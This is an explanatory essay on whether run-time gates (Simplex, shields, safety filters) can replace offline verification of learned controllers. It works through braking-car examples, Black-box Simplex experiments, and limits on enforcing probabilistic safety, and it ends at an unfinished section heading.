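# Whether checking actions at run time can replace verifying a learned policy in advance

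## What does it mean to check a policy's actions instead of the policy?

Run-time assurance is a way to keep an automated system safe by supervising it while it runs. A small, trusted program checks each action the system's controller proposes and either allows it or substitutes an action from a simpler controller. Formal verification instead proves mathematically, before the system is switched on, that the controller will never cause a forbidden outcome. Control engineers have worked on run-time assurance since the 1990s, and machine learning has made it more important because learned controllers are often too complex to prove safe. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification directly to large neural networks, as well as difficulty specifying what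 such a network should do. If run-time supervision could replace the proof, engineers could deploy a learned controller without first solving these problems.

### The parts, and two different proofs

A self-driving car's *policy* is the learned system that chooses its actions from observations, such as a steering angle from camera images and speed. Whether a steering angle is safe depends on where the car goes next and what is there, so any claim about safety also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that without a world model one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, although the outcome is usually what is worth verifying.

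The *safety specification* is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In the simplest case it is a set of states that the system must never leave. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, sorted the states of industrial plants into operational states, which the plant needs to do its job; mishap states, which involve damage or injury; and hazardous states, which are neither. A safety specification in their sense rules out the mishap states. A separate performance specification covers response time and accuracy.

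*Offline verification* means proving before deployment that a particular policy meets the safety specification on the world model. The alternative is to leave the policy unverified and check its proposed actions at run time. This check, called a *gate*, either passes an action or replaces it with one from a simpler *fallback controller*.

Let x be the current state, u an action, F(x, u) the set of states that the world model allows next, and S the set of acceptable states. The policy π proposes the action π(x). The gate G returns this action if it passes the check, and otherwise returns the fallback controller's action β(x). Both claims below concern runs that begin in an agreed set of starting states.

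| | Offline verification | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This policy is safe on the model | Any policy behind this gate is safe on the model |
| Formally | For the one given π, every run whose next state lies in F(x, π(x)) stays in S | For every π, every run whose next state lies in F(x, G(x, π(x))) stays in S |
| What the proof must analyse | Policy and world model | Gate, fallback controller and world model |
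| After retraining the policy | Someone must prove the claim again | The proof still holds |

The gated claim can be easier to prove than the claim about π alone, even though it covers every possible policy, including terrible ones. The check doesn't use π's internals, so it is enough to prove that the system stays in S whatever sequence of actions is proposed. That proof doesn't involve the network or its parameters, only parts that engineers can deliberately keep simple.

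The drawback is that a proof about the gated system gives no information about the policy. The gated claim holds even for a policy that proposes a collision at every step, because the fallback controller ends up driving the car. This proof also depends on the world model F, as a proof about the policy itself would. If F leaves out black ice, neither covers icy roads.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, illustrates most of the argument with a toy example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). In the example, programmers can verify a slow sorting program, BubbleSort, but not a complicated fast one. They can still use the fast one inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or alter any (otherwise it could return any ordered list). The wrapper then checks in linear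 time that the result is in order, and a timer catches a program that never finishes. If the check fails or the time runs out, BubbleSort sorts the list. The system therefore sorts correctly whatever replaces the fast program, even a human, as Sha remarks. It also has a guaranteed minimum speed, which the programmers can raise by verifying a faster replacement for BubbleSort.

Sorting is an easy case, though, because checking an ordered list takes much less work than producing one, and a wrong answer does no damage while it sits inside the wrapper. A steering command takes effect as soon as the car executes it, and Sha acknowledges that there may be no way to determine whether a complex controller's command is correct. He therefore proposes checking only whether recovery remains possible afterwards. The system can execute a command of unknown quality as long as the resulting state stays within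 the stability margin, where the simple controller can still take over. The gate rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, whether or not they are good choices.

### One idea under several names

This arrangement of a complex controller, a simple one and a switch between them is the *Simplex architecture*. Sha and colleagues designed it to let factories and defence systems replace software while running, not to make learned policies safe. They describe a plant whose line manager refused an improvement that had already worked in a pilot, because the previous change to the code had brought the whole process down. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. That protects against broken hardware, but upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, however good the new version is, and upgrading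 the majority lets a bug take down the system.

Sha and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the redundant controllers disagree. Two controllers could issue different commands as long as both met the same requirements for the plant. They deliberately placed no conditions on a controller's internal states, since the plant's observed behaviour was enough to evaluate the controller. This approach already checked a policy's actions instead of the policy itself, though it was developed for hand-written software some two decades before anyone needed it for large neural networks.

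*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes the version that most later work follows. An uncertified "advanced controller" normally runs the plant. A "decision module" watches the state and hands control to a "baseline controller" if the plant could leave its safety region within the next update period. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. The paper adds that such techniques matter more as controllers increasingly include unverified machine-learning algorithms.

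The unverified part does not have to be software. Sha's first example is a patient who presses a button to release morphine from an infusion pump. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump has to be certifiably safe whatever the patient does. In his aviation example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller. Boeing based the secondary controller on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, treats Simplex as a general method for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

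Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, call the gate a *shield*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) construct one automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. They place it either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from at each decision, or after the learner, where it checks the chosen action and corrects it only if the action would violate the specification. In either position, the shield can provide protection during training, which matters because the policy makes errors as it learns.

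Control theorists use the term *safety filter* for a component that checks a controller's actions and corrects them where necessary. The filter in *SEO* (2023), a framework for neural controllers in vehicles, receives a steering command, evaluates a safety function of the car's distance and angle to an obstacle, and corrects the command if necessary. Filters differ in how they represent the region where the system can remain safe. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) contrasts two methods. Control barrier functions rely on a region that engineers compute explicitly, which may be smaller than necessary. Predictive safety filters define the region implicitly through an optimisation problem, and solving it while the system runs takes more computation.

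The terms "shield", "filter" and "run-time assurance" overlap so much that the choice between them matters little. *SEO* gives a "controller shield" as its example of a filter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces run-time assurance as a collection of safety-filtering approaches and includes Simplex in that literature. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) classes a method called "model predictive shielding" as a filter and compares it with two others in a single framework. The designs do differ. Classic Simplex hands the whole plant to another controller, whereas many filters adjust one command and leave the policy in charge, so the fallback may be only a rule for correcting actions. But all of these are gates in the sense above, because a trusted mechanism stands between the proposed action and the world, and the safety argument does not depend on where the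 proposal came from.

### Where guaranteed safe AI stands

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a research programme that applies this kind of engineering to advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues define it by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the model. The guarantee might be a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The verifier may examine either the AI system or only its output, and they hold that such a guarantee stands even if the AI remains uninterpretable. When they compare their programme with older proposals for confining an AI in a "box", they describe formal verification of the AI's output as the "gate". In a footnote, they include both run-time verification and static verification, their term for offline verification, in the programme.

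Dalrymple and colleagues also give a reason to expect the proof to be easier if it rests on a world model than on an understanding of the policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. The example somewhat favors their argument, since people invented the rules of chess and can write them down exactly, which nobody can do for traffic. They accept that whether the world model or the policy is easier to make interpretable is an empirical question in each domain. They add that refusing an action is not enough. Disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

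The largest attempt to put the programme into practice is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the paper above, wrote its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (2024, version 1.1 of the programme thesis), and calls his approach a "gatekeeper". The name is misleading for readers from control theory, where *gatekeeper* is one of the safety filters that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* reviews. Dalrymple's gatekeeper is mainly a workflow for proving a system safe before deployment. AI models help humans build the world model and the specification. Other models search for proofs about the neural network itself, covering how it will behave once it controls a physical system. A training process then adapts a powerful model into a network that is easy to verify.

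In a list of methods for training policies, Dalrymple suggests that developers could certify a decision-making system that contains a verifier fast enough to run in real time, instead of certifying one network for all situations. He expects this to help where checking every case in advance would take exponential computation, and he cites black-box Simplex, a later variant of Sha's architecture. He also asks for a backup policy, with stronger guarantees but lower performance, for use when verification of the main policy fails. He recommends run-time checks even for a network that already has an offline proof, so that operators notice when the real environment differs from the modelled one. In that case the checks supplement advance verification of the network rather than replace it.

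Version 2.0 appeared in May 2026 under a new programme director, Nora Ammann. By then, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme that contained this list and moved £18 million towards tools for formal modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes one possible application as a closed loop of main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of the whole system. This is Simplex, though Ammann does not call it that. Later in 2026, Zheng and colleagues used the name for the run-time layer of their own scheme.

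Version 2.0 keeps offline verification alongside gates. The composite is one of several kinds of application, and the programme's initial focus is cybersecurity. Ammann still wants mathematical certificates for neural networks that control physical systems, such as one that keeps a power grid stable. Run-time monitoring appears separately, as an additional line of defence. The composite can be certified whether or not its main controller has a proof of its own.

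### Three meanings of "substitute"

Sha's account counts against the strongest claim made for gates, that putting a check in front of a policy makes offline proof unnecessary. Before deploying a system of this type, engineers still have to verify that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software around it. They also have to verify that the simple component runs on time and works correctly under every fault that the designers have assumed. Users who rely on a gate without any offline proof are therefore trusting it for other reasons.

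A more careful claim is that a gate lets us prove properties of the gate, the fallback controller and the world model instead of the policy. This is the claim in the right-hand column of the table, and Dalrymple's real-time verifier would make this substitution. It is worthwhile only in domains where the new proof is easier than the one it replaces, a fallback controller exists, and a check on individual actions can enforce the specification.

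The weakest claim is that a gate adds a layer of protection. Developers verify the policy as far as they can and use the gate to catch whatever the proof missed, which is close to Dalrymple's advice about networks that already have a certificate. An error in the gate then matters less, because there is separate evidence for the policy. But verifying a complex learned policy, the problem that made gates attractive, is as hard as before. All three claims are tested in the next sections, starting with the safety argument that relocation depends on.

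## How can a gate keep an unverified policy safe?

A gate that only checks whether the next state is acceptable can act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is still acceptable, but no action can prevent the crash. The gate has to step in earlier, while the fallback controller can still stop the car.

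Engineers therefore prove safety for a smaller set of states, the *recoverable set* R. It contains the states from which, according to the world model, the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. Its size depends on the fallback. R includes states much closer to the wall if the fallback brakes fully than if it only lets the car coast.

### The induction and its premises

As before, F(x, u) is the set of states that the world model allows after action u in state x, S is the set of acceptable states, and β(x) is the fallback controller's action. The proof uses three facts:

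- Every state in R is acceptable, so R lies inside S.
- If x is in R, every state in F(x, β(x)) is also in R, so the fallback controller never leads out of R.
- The gate passes an action u in state x only if every state in F(x, u) is in R. Otherwise it substitutes β(x).

Suppose the system starts in R. The gate passes the policy's action only if every state that can follow is in R. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback controller's action, which also leads only to states in R. The system is therefore in R at the next decision and, by induction, stays in R, and so in S, for as long as it runs.

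The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action, so it covers even a policy designed to cause a crash using full knowledge of how the gate works. It does depend on the fact about the fallback controller. Without that, the gate could reach a state where it has to reject every proposed action and has no safe substitute.

Most of the difficulty lies in making the premises true. Written out in full, they are:

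1. The system starts in R.
2. The safety specification captures what people actually want to avoid, and it takes the form of a set of states never to leave.
3. From every state in R, the fallback controller keeps the system in R.
4. The gate's check is correct, so it never passes an action that could lead out of R on the world model. It may refuse actions that are in fact safe, which costs performance but not safety.
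5. The world model is sound: the real next state is always one that the model allows, and nothing unacceptable happens between two decisions.
6. The gate knows the current state, or at least a set of states that is certain to contain it.
7. The gate answers in time, every action goes through it, and the policy has no other way of affecting the world, the gate or the fallback controller.

Engineers can prove mathematically that the fallback controller and the check are correct on the model, but they can only collect evidence that the model is sound and that the sensors report the true state, because these are claims about the physical world. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* presents run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the policy.

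### A braking car

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s², and the gate makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller brakes fully until the car stops. Stopping from speed v takes v²/12 metres, so R consists of the states in which the obstacle is at least that far away. At 20 m/s the distance is 400/12 = 33.3 m.

Now the policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². The car will do so for 0.1 seconds before the gate can intervene again. In that time it covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/12 = 34.341 m to stop. The gate should therefore pass the action only if the obstacle is at least 2.015 + 34.341 = 36.356 m away, or 36.4 m after rounding up. The same calculation for three possible actions gives:

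| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.015 m | 20.3 m/s | 34.341 m | 36.356 m |
| Hold speed | 2.000 m | 20.0 m/s | 33.333 m | 35.333 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 1.970 m | 19.4 m/s | 31.363 m | 33.333 m |

The last row confirms the premise about the fallback controller. A car exactly at the edge of R that brakes fully is still exactly at the edge one step later.

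A hostile policy might output full acceleration at every step. If the obstacle is 36 m away, the gate overrides the policy and brakes for four steps, slowing the car to 17.6 m/s. At that speed acceleration is just permissible, so the gate allows it for one step. It then overrides the policy at every later step, and the car stops about 4 mm short of the obstacle. The proof allows this because the specification accepts any distance above zero. In practice engineers would add a margin, since the same car would have crashed on a wet road.

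Some gates examine only the state, not the action the policy proposes. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a framework for programming robots, switches to the safe controller whenever any possible action could take the system out of its safe set within two decision periods. Looking two periods ahead ensures that the safe controller runs at least once before the system could leave the safe set. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², this gate must allow for 0.2 seconds of acceleration, during which the car covers 4.06 m, and another 35.36 m to stop. It therefore starts braking at 39.4 m, even when the policy proposes only to hold the car's speed.

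The theorem that Desai and colleagues prove holds for any policy, whatever its code, as long as its actions stay within the physical limits that the designers have assumed. The condition is needed because the gate allows for the worst action within those limits. If the designers assume that the car can't accelerate faster than 3 m/s² but its motor can reach 5 m/s², the proof no longer applies.

### How the gate recognises a recoverable state

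For the car, R follows from a standard physics formula, but for most systems nobody has such a formula. As with the safety filters described earlier, engineers can define R explicitly or implicitly. An explicit R might be the set of states where some function h(x) is at least zero, so the gate only has to evaluate h. However, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the methods for finding such a set do not scale well to complicated systems with many variables.

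R can be defined implicitly by simulating the fallback controller. At each decision, the gate simulates the fallback taking over. It accepts the state if the system stays acceptable throughout the simulation and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe to remain in. Examples of such states are a parked car, an aeroplane circling in a safe place, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A finite simulation can therefore establish safety for all later times, and engineers only have to find a small safe set by hand, which is generally much easier than finding a large one.

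The simulation's predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery gets longer. The simulation also calculates the state only at separate instants, so a strict proof must bound what happens between them. The argument still assumes that the fallback controller will do the same thing when it takes over as it did in the simulation. A fixed rule such as full braking will do so, but a controller that searches for a good manoeuvre each time might find one during the check and fail to find one a moment later.

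### Black-box Simplex

The variant of Simplex that Dalrymple cites avoids this last problem by storing the manoeuvre. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, leave both the policy and the fallback controller unverified. Their gate keeps a list of commands that it has already checked. The list must be *permanently safe*: if the system executes the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, every state along the way is acceptable, whatever disturbances the model allows. Each decision has five steps:

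1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with its own commands for bringing the system to safety.
3. The gate checks whether the sequence is permanently safe. If it is, the gate stores it in place of the old one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the gate keeps the old sequence.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the gate removes that command from the list. If only one command is left, the gate keeps it for repetition.
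5. The system moves to its next state, which depends on the command and on any disturbance.

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 36.4 m away. The policy proposes accelerating, and the fallback controller adds commands to brake until the car stops and then one that keeps the brakes on. When the gate simulates this sequence, the car stops about 4 cm short of the obstacle, so the gate stores the sequence and the car accelerates. A tenth of a second later, the policy proposes accelerating again. Braking after that would no longer stop the car in time, so the gate rejects the new sequence and executes the next command in the stored one, which is to brake. It would do the same if the fallback controller had failed in the meantime or had proposed unsafe commands.

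Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a permanently safe sequence and the gate accepts only permanently safe sequences, then the system is safe regardless of what the policy and the fallback controller output. The proof is the same induction as before, applied to the stored sequence. The first sequence is permanently safe from the starting state by assumption. After the system executes the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, because the definition covers everything that could happen along the way. The gate replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one, so it always has a safe plan for the system's current state.

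Black-box Simplex removes the need for an offline proof of the fallback controller. Classic Simplex needs a proof that the fallback recovers the system from every state in R, which may contain infinitely many states. In Black-box Simplex, the gate only needs one working plan for the current state, which it can check while the system runs. Engineers must supply only the first plan in advance. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, a longer version of the work, that this should be much easier than supplying a controller that is safe from any state the policy might reach. For a car that starts at rest, the first plan can be to stay there.

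A bad fallback controller rarely produces a plan that passes the gate, so the system keeps falling back on its stored sequence. Even a gate that rejected every plan would satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, on a property they call transparency. The policy keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback controller finds a safe plan beginning with that command whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan. Few real fallback controllers will always find such a plan, so the theorem describes an ideal more than it predicts how often a real gate will intervene.

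The method depends on an accurate world model, as offline verification does. Unlike a fallback controller that reacts to the state, a fixed list of commands can't correct for a gust of wind, so the range of states the system might reach widens with every step of the prediction. The longer the plan, the harder it is to show that all of those states are acceptable.

### Tests with robots and fighter aircraft

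Mehmood and colleagues tried the method in simulation on two problems where nobody had verified either controller. In the first, robots start on a circle of radius 10 and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 apart. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem at each step and can fail to find a good solution. The experimenters made failure more likely by limiting the number of iterations. With seven robots, the fallback controller proposed paths that crossed at step 11. The gate rejected them, and the stored sequence brought all seven robots to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the gate rejected ten proposals, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 apart.

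That run was lucky. When Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the twelve-robot experiment 20 times, an average of only about 8% of the robots arrived at or near their targets within 200 steps. With thirteen or more robots, none did. These results are consistent with the safety theorem, which covers collisions but not arrival.

The second problem uses a detailed model of the F-16 fighter, with 16 variables per aircraft. The policy sends every aircraft straight across a circle, so they would all collide in the middle. The fallback controller consists of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The designers of ACAS Xu had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues list several other reasons not to trust it with more than two. When the networks controlled three aircraft without a gate, two came within 175 feet of each other,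 and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With a gate that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the gate kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The gate also interfered less than the collision-avoidance system did on its own. With four aircraft both versions were safe, but the system's networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the gated version let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to the policy's straight-line paths. The required distance was also easy to change with the gate, whereas changing it in the original system would have meant recomputing the decision tables and retraining the networks. Sheikhi and colleagues ran seven aircraft with required distances of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and the gate prevented collisions in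 all three cases. Without it, the aircraft had come within 277 feet of each other.

These are good demonstrations that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system. They don't test the premise about the world model, since the gate's predictions came from the same kind of model that was used in place of the real aircraft. Computing time might also be a problem. Mehmood and colleagues report that the simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the gate decides every two seconds. A separate processor for each aircraft could therefore simulate 110 seconds of flight per decision. A single processor simulating all fifteen could cover only about seven seconds, which is very little time to plan an escape and then confirm that the aircraft are flying apart. The robots were an easier case, since the check took about two milliseconds on a laptop even with disturbances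 in the model.

### What still needs an offline proof

Black-box Simplex does much of the work at run time, but the word "permanently" in its definition still depends on an argument made in advance, because a gate can only simulate a finite stretch of time. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues use geometry to show that they will never collide if no two are on crossing paths at the end of the sequence and none accelerates afterwards. For the aircraft, the gate waits until all distances between them have been growing for several seconds and every aircraft is banking by less than 15 degrees. The distances will then keep growing if the aircraft fly straight and level from there on. But an aircraft that is still banking slightly isn't flying quite straight, so this step is less rigorous than the rest of the proof.

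Engineers also have to prove that the gate's check is correct. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center did this for a general version of Simplex in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024). They used PVS, an interactive theorem prover that checks each step of the proof, and modeled the whole system as a *hybrid program*, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their gate checks a switching condition M at least once every τ seconds. The policy keeps control until the gate finds that M is false, and then the fallback controller takes over.

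They prove a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller claims. Let S now stand for the condition that the state is acceptable, and let G be a condition under which it is safe to hand control to the fallback controller. Engineers who want to use the rule must show that:

- at the start, S is true and at least one of M and G is true;
- while the policy runs under the gate's supervision, S stays true, and if M becomes false then G is true;
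- if the fallback controller starts where G is true, S stays true for as long as it runs.

G serves as the recoverable set here. Engineers can establish the claim about the policy without analyzing the network. They only have to consider what any policy could do in the τ seconds between two checks, which requires a limit on its actions, such as a maximum acceleration.

In the NASA example, a vehicle again has to stop before a wall. It starts at rest, the policy can accelerate at up to A, and the fallback controller brakes at A. Setting A = 6 m/s² and the usable road to 66.7 m matches the earlier car. Under full acceleration, the vehicle reaches 20 m/s after 33.3 m, which is halfway, and needs the other half to stop. G therefore requires the vehicle to be in the first half of the road and going no faster than 20 m/s.

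M has to be stricter than G because the vehicle may pass the halfway point just after a check. If the gate checks every 0.1 seconds, it must hand over control once the vehicle has passed 31.4 m, so that even a vehicle accelerating fully from just before that point is still in the first half at the next check. The formula that Slagel and colleagues print for this distance omits A in two places, so it is correct only if A = 1. The 31.4 m given here comes from the corrected formula. They report that they discovered the upper limit on τ when their attempted proof failed without one.

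The example also shows that safety can depend on the starting state. M tests position and speed separately, so a vehicle that has gone 31.3 m and is moving at 20 m/s would pass. If it then accelerated until the next check, it would overrun the limit by about 2 m. This can't happen to a vehicle that started at rest, because its speed at 31.3 m is at most 19.4 m/s. But the claim about the policy, as printed, covers any vehicle still short of the limit, including the faster one. The machine-checked proof presumably uses the starting condition as well. A gate that compared the distance with v²/12, as in the earlier example, would refuse the faster vehicle regardless of its starting state.

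In a follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues add a rule for handing control back to the policy and apply the framework to three drone operations. The proofs again produced requirements that designers could use. In one operation, an unverified controller flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular zone, and the fallback controller turns it round if it leaves. The proof needs a ring of spare airspace around the zone. The ring is wide enough if its width equals the distance the aircraft can fly between two checks plus twice its largest turning radius, so a gate that checks less often needs more airspace.

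These proofs are about a mathematical model of the gate. They don't show that the program running on the drone implements this model, that it meets its deadlines, or that the drone moves as the equations predict. Slagel and colleagues explicitly don't address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. Someone has to verify the gate's code separately, including the routines that predict future states, because an error there could let an unsafe action through.

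Learning the recoverable set from data doesn't avoid the offline work either. Researchers sometimes train a neural network as a *certificate*, a function such as h that marks where the system is safe, and then use it in a shield. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that such a shield carries no guarantee if nobody has verified the certificate, so engineers still have to prove that a neural network satisfies the conditions of a certificate. The paper proposes doing this while the system runs, in a setting that it compares to black-box Simplex.

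## Can a gate guarantee a limit on the probability of harm?

The proof in the previous section works because the requirement "never leave the acceptable states" can be checked one action at a time. If the system is in R and the next action keeps it in R, it doesn't matter what happened earlier or what could have happened instead. In many systems, though, every useful action carries some risk, so users may settle for the weaker requirement that the system reach a bad state with probability at most p. This is much harder to enforce one action at a time, because the probability depends on the whole run and on every other way the run could have gone.

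The usual world model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

### Small risks add up

Suppose a gate allows any action whose chance of causing an accident is at most 10⁻⁴. If the system takes 10,000 such actions and their risks are independent, the probability of at least one accident can be as high as 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 63%. The car in the earlier example, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, takes 10,000 actions in less than 17 minutes. Keeping the probability of an accident over those 10,000 actions to 1% requires a limit of about 10⁻⁶ per action.

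A gate could enforce that lower cap. The guarantee would hold even if the risks weren't independent, since the probability of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the separate risks. But the cap only works for runs of a known length, because any fixed risk per action eventually adds up to near certainty. It is also needlessly strict, since the gate would refuse a single action with a risk of 0.5% even if every other action in the run were safe.

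The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. A car that keeps to a limit of 1% per trip can have a 63% chance of at least one accident in a hundred trips, so a limit means little unless the period it covers is specified.

### Why the gate needs a memory

A better gate would keep track of risk instead of capping each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of this approach. For each state s, let r(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s under the policy that minimizes that probability. The risk of an action is the average of r over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This definition assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible after the action.

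The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, applied to this setting, allows an action only if its risk is no higher than r(s). The states where r is zero form the recoverable set, and if the system starts there, the gate keeps it there with certainty. But the gate also blocks an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm whenever one with no risk is available.

The common remedy is the *δ-shield*, which Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It passes an action if the action's risk is at most 1/δ times r(s), the lowest achievable risk, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action's risk may be up to twice the lowest achievable risk. This rule doesn't depend on the overall limit. If the limit and the lowest achievable risk are both 10%, the gate will pass an action with a risk of 15%, which breaks the limit in one step.

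Several actions together can break the limit even when no single one does. Heck and colleagues show this with a three-step problem, which could describe a delivery robot crossing three streets. At each of the first two, the robot can wait for the light, which has no risk, or run across, which has a 10% risk of an accident. The third street has no light, so the 10% risk there is unavoidable. The total risk is 10% if the robot waits at both lights, 19% if it runs across one of those streets, and 27.1% if it runs across both.

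Suppose the limit is 20%, so the robot may run one light but not both. (The paper's original example uses a limit of 10%, which running even one light would exceed.) At each light the lowest achievable risk is 10%, and running it raises the risk to 19%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the robot to run both lights, for a total risk of 27.1%. Raising δ to 0.6 makes the shield block running at both lights, even if the robot would run only one. The right decision at the second light depends on what the robot did at the first, so a gate that uses only the current state can't allow the robot to run either light alone and still prevent it from running both.

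### Why memory is not enough

Heck and colleagues prove that a gate cannot always allow exactly the policies that respect the limit, even with a complete record of the run. They call a gate safe if every policy run through it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never changes an action of a policy that was already within the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state Markov decision process in which no gate has both.

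Their example has two branches and a limit of 50%. Say that chance sends the robot down the left or the right road with equal probability. On each road it can take a safe action or one that is certain to cause an accident. Ignoring policies that choose at random, there are four possibilities:

| Policy | On the left road | On the right road | Probability of an accident | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
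| A | Safe | Safe | 0% | Yes |
| B | Accident | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| C | Safe | Accident | 50% | Yes |
| D | Accident | Accident | 100% | No |

Suppose the robot is on the left road and its policy proposes the action that causes an accident. The policy could be B, which is within the limit, or D, which isn't. The gate receives the same history in both cases, so it has to treat them alike. If it blocks the action, it interferes with B and so isn't maximally permissive.

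If the gate passes the action, it must stop D on the right road, or D will cause an accident every time. But on the right road D looks exactly like C, so the gate has to interfere with C as well. Either way, it changes the behaviour of a policy that respected the limit.

A 50% limit on the probability of an accident would be absurdly high, but the argument also works with a limit of 1% if the robot reaches the fork in only one of every fifty runs. The limit applies to both roads together, while the gate has information only about the road the robot is on. Enforcing the limit requires knowing what the policy would have done on the other road, which even a better record of the run wouldn't show.

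### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

A gate must therefore assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. The *optimistic* gate of Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible there. The gate keeps a running total of the risk the policy adds during the run. Each action contributes the difference between its risk and r(s), multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The gate passes an action unless it would push the total above the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start, in which case the gate substitutes one of the safest actions.

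For the robot crossing streets, this allowance is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. Running across the first street adds 9 points, so the gate allows it. Running across the second would add another 8.1, so the gate makes the robot wait. But the optimistic gate fails at the fork. An accident on either road adds 50% × 100 = 50 points, which equals the allowance, so the gate allows every action of policy D and an accident is certain.

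The *pessimistic* gate assumes the worst about the other branches, so it allows a risky action only after the policy has been cautious enough. A robot that never waits has a total risk of 27.1%, so under a limit of 20% it must first reduce that risk by 7.1 percentage points. Waiting at the first light reduces it by 8.1 points, and the gate then lets the robot run across the second street. The gate doesn't let a robot run first and wait later, although the total risk would also be 19%. At the fork, the pessimistic gate prevents both accidents, so it interferes with B and C as well as D.

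If the policy chooses at random, the gate needs the probability of each action as input, as well as the action chosen. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the first light to decide whether to run it. This adds 4.5 points of risk, which the optimistic gate allows, but gains only 4.05 points for caution, too few for the pessimistic gate.

The optimistic gate never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, and the pessimistic gate keeps every policy within it. Only the pessimistic gate provides a safety guarantee in the sense used in earlier sections.

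The *saturated* gates lie between them, which are safe but couldn't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. At the fork, one saturated gate allows the accident on the left road but never on the right, and another does the reverse. A third lets the policy choose the dangerous action with a probability of up to 50% on either road. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated gates always exist. There are usually many, and none is more permissive than the others in every respect, so someone has to decide which risks to allow.

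### Building a gate from recorded behaviour

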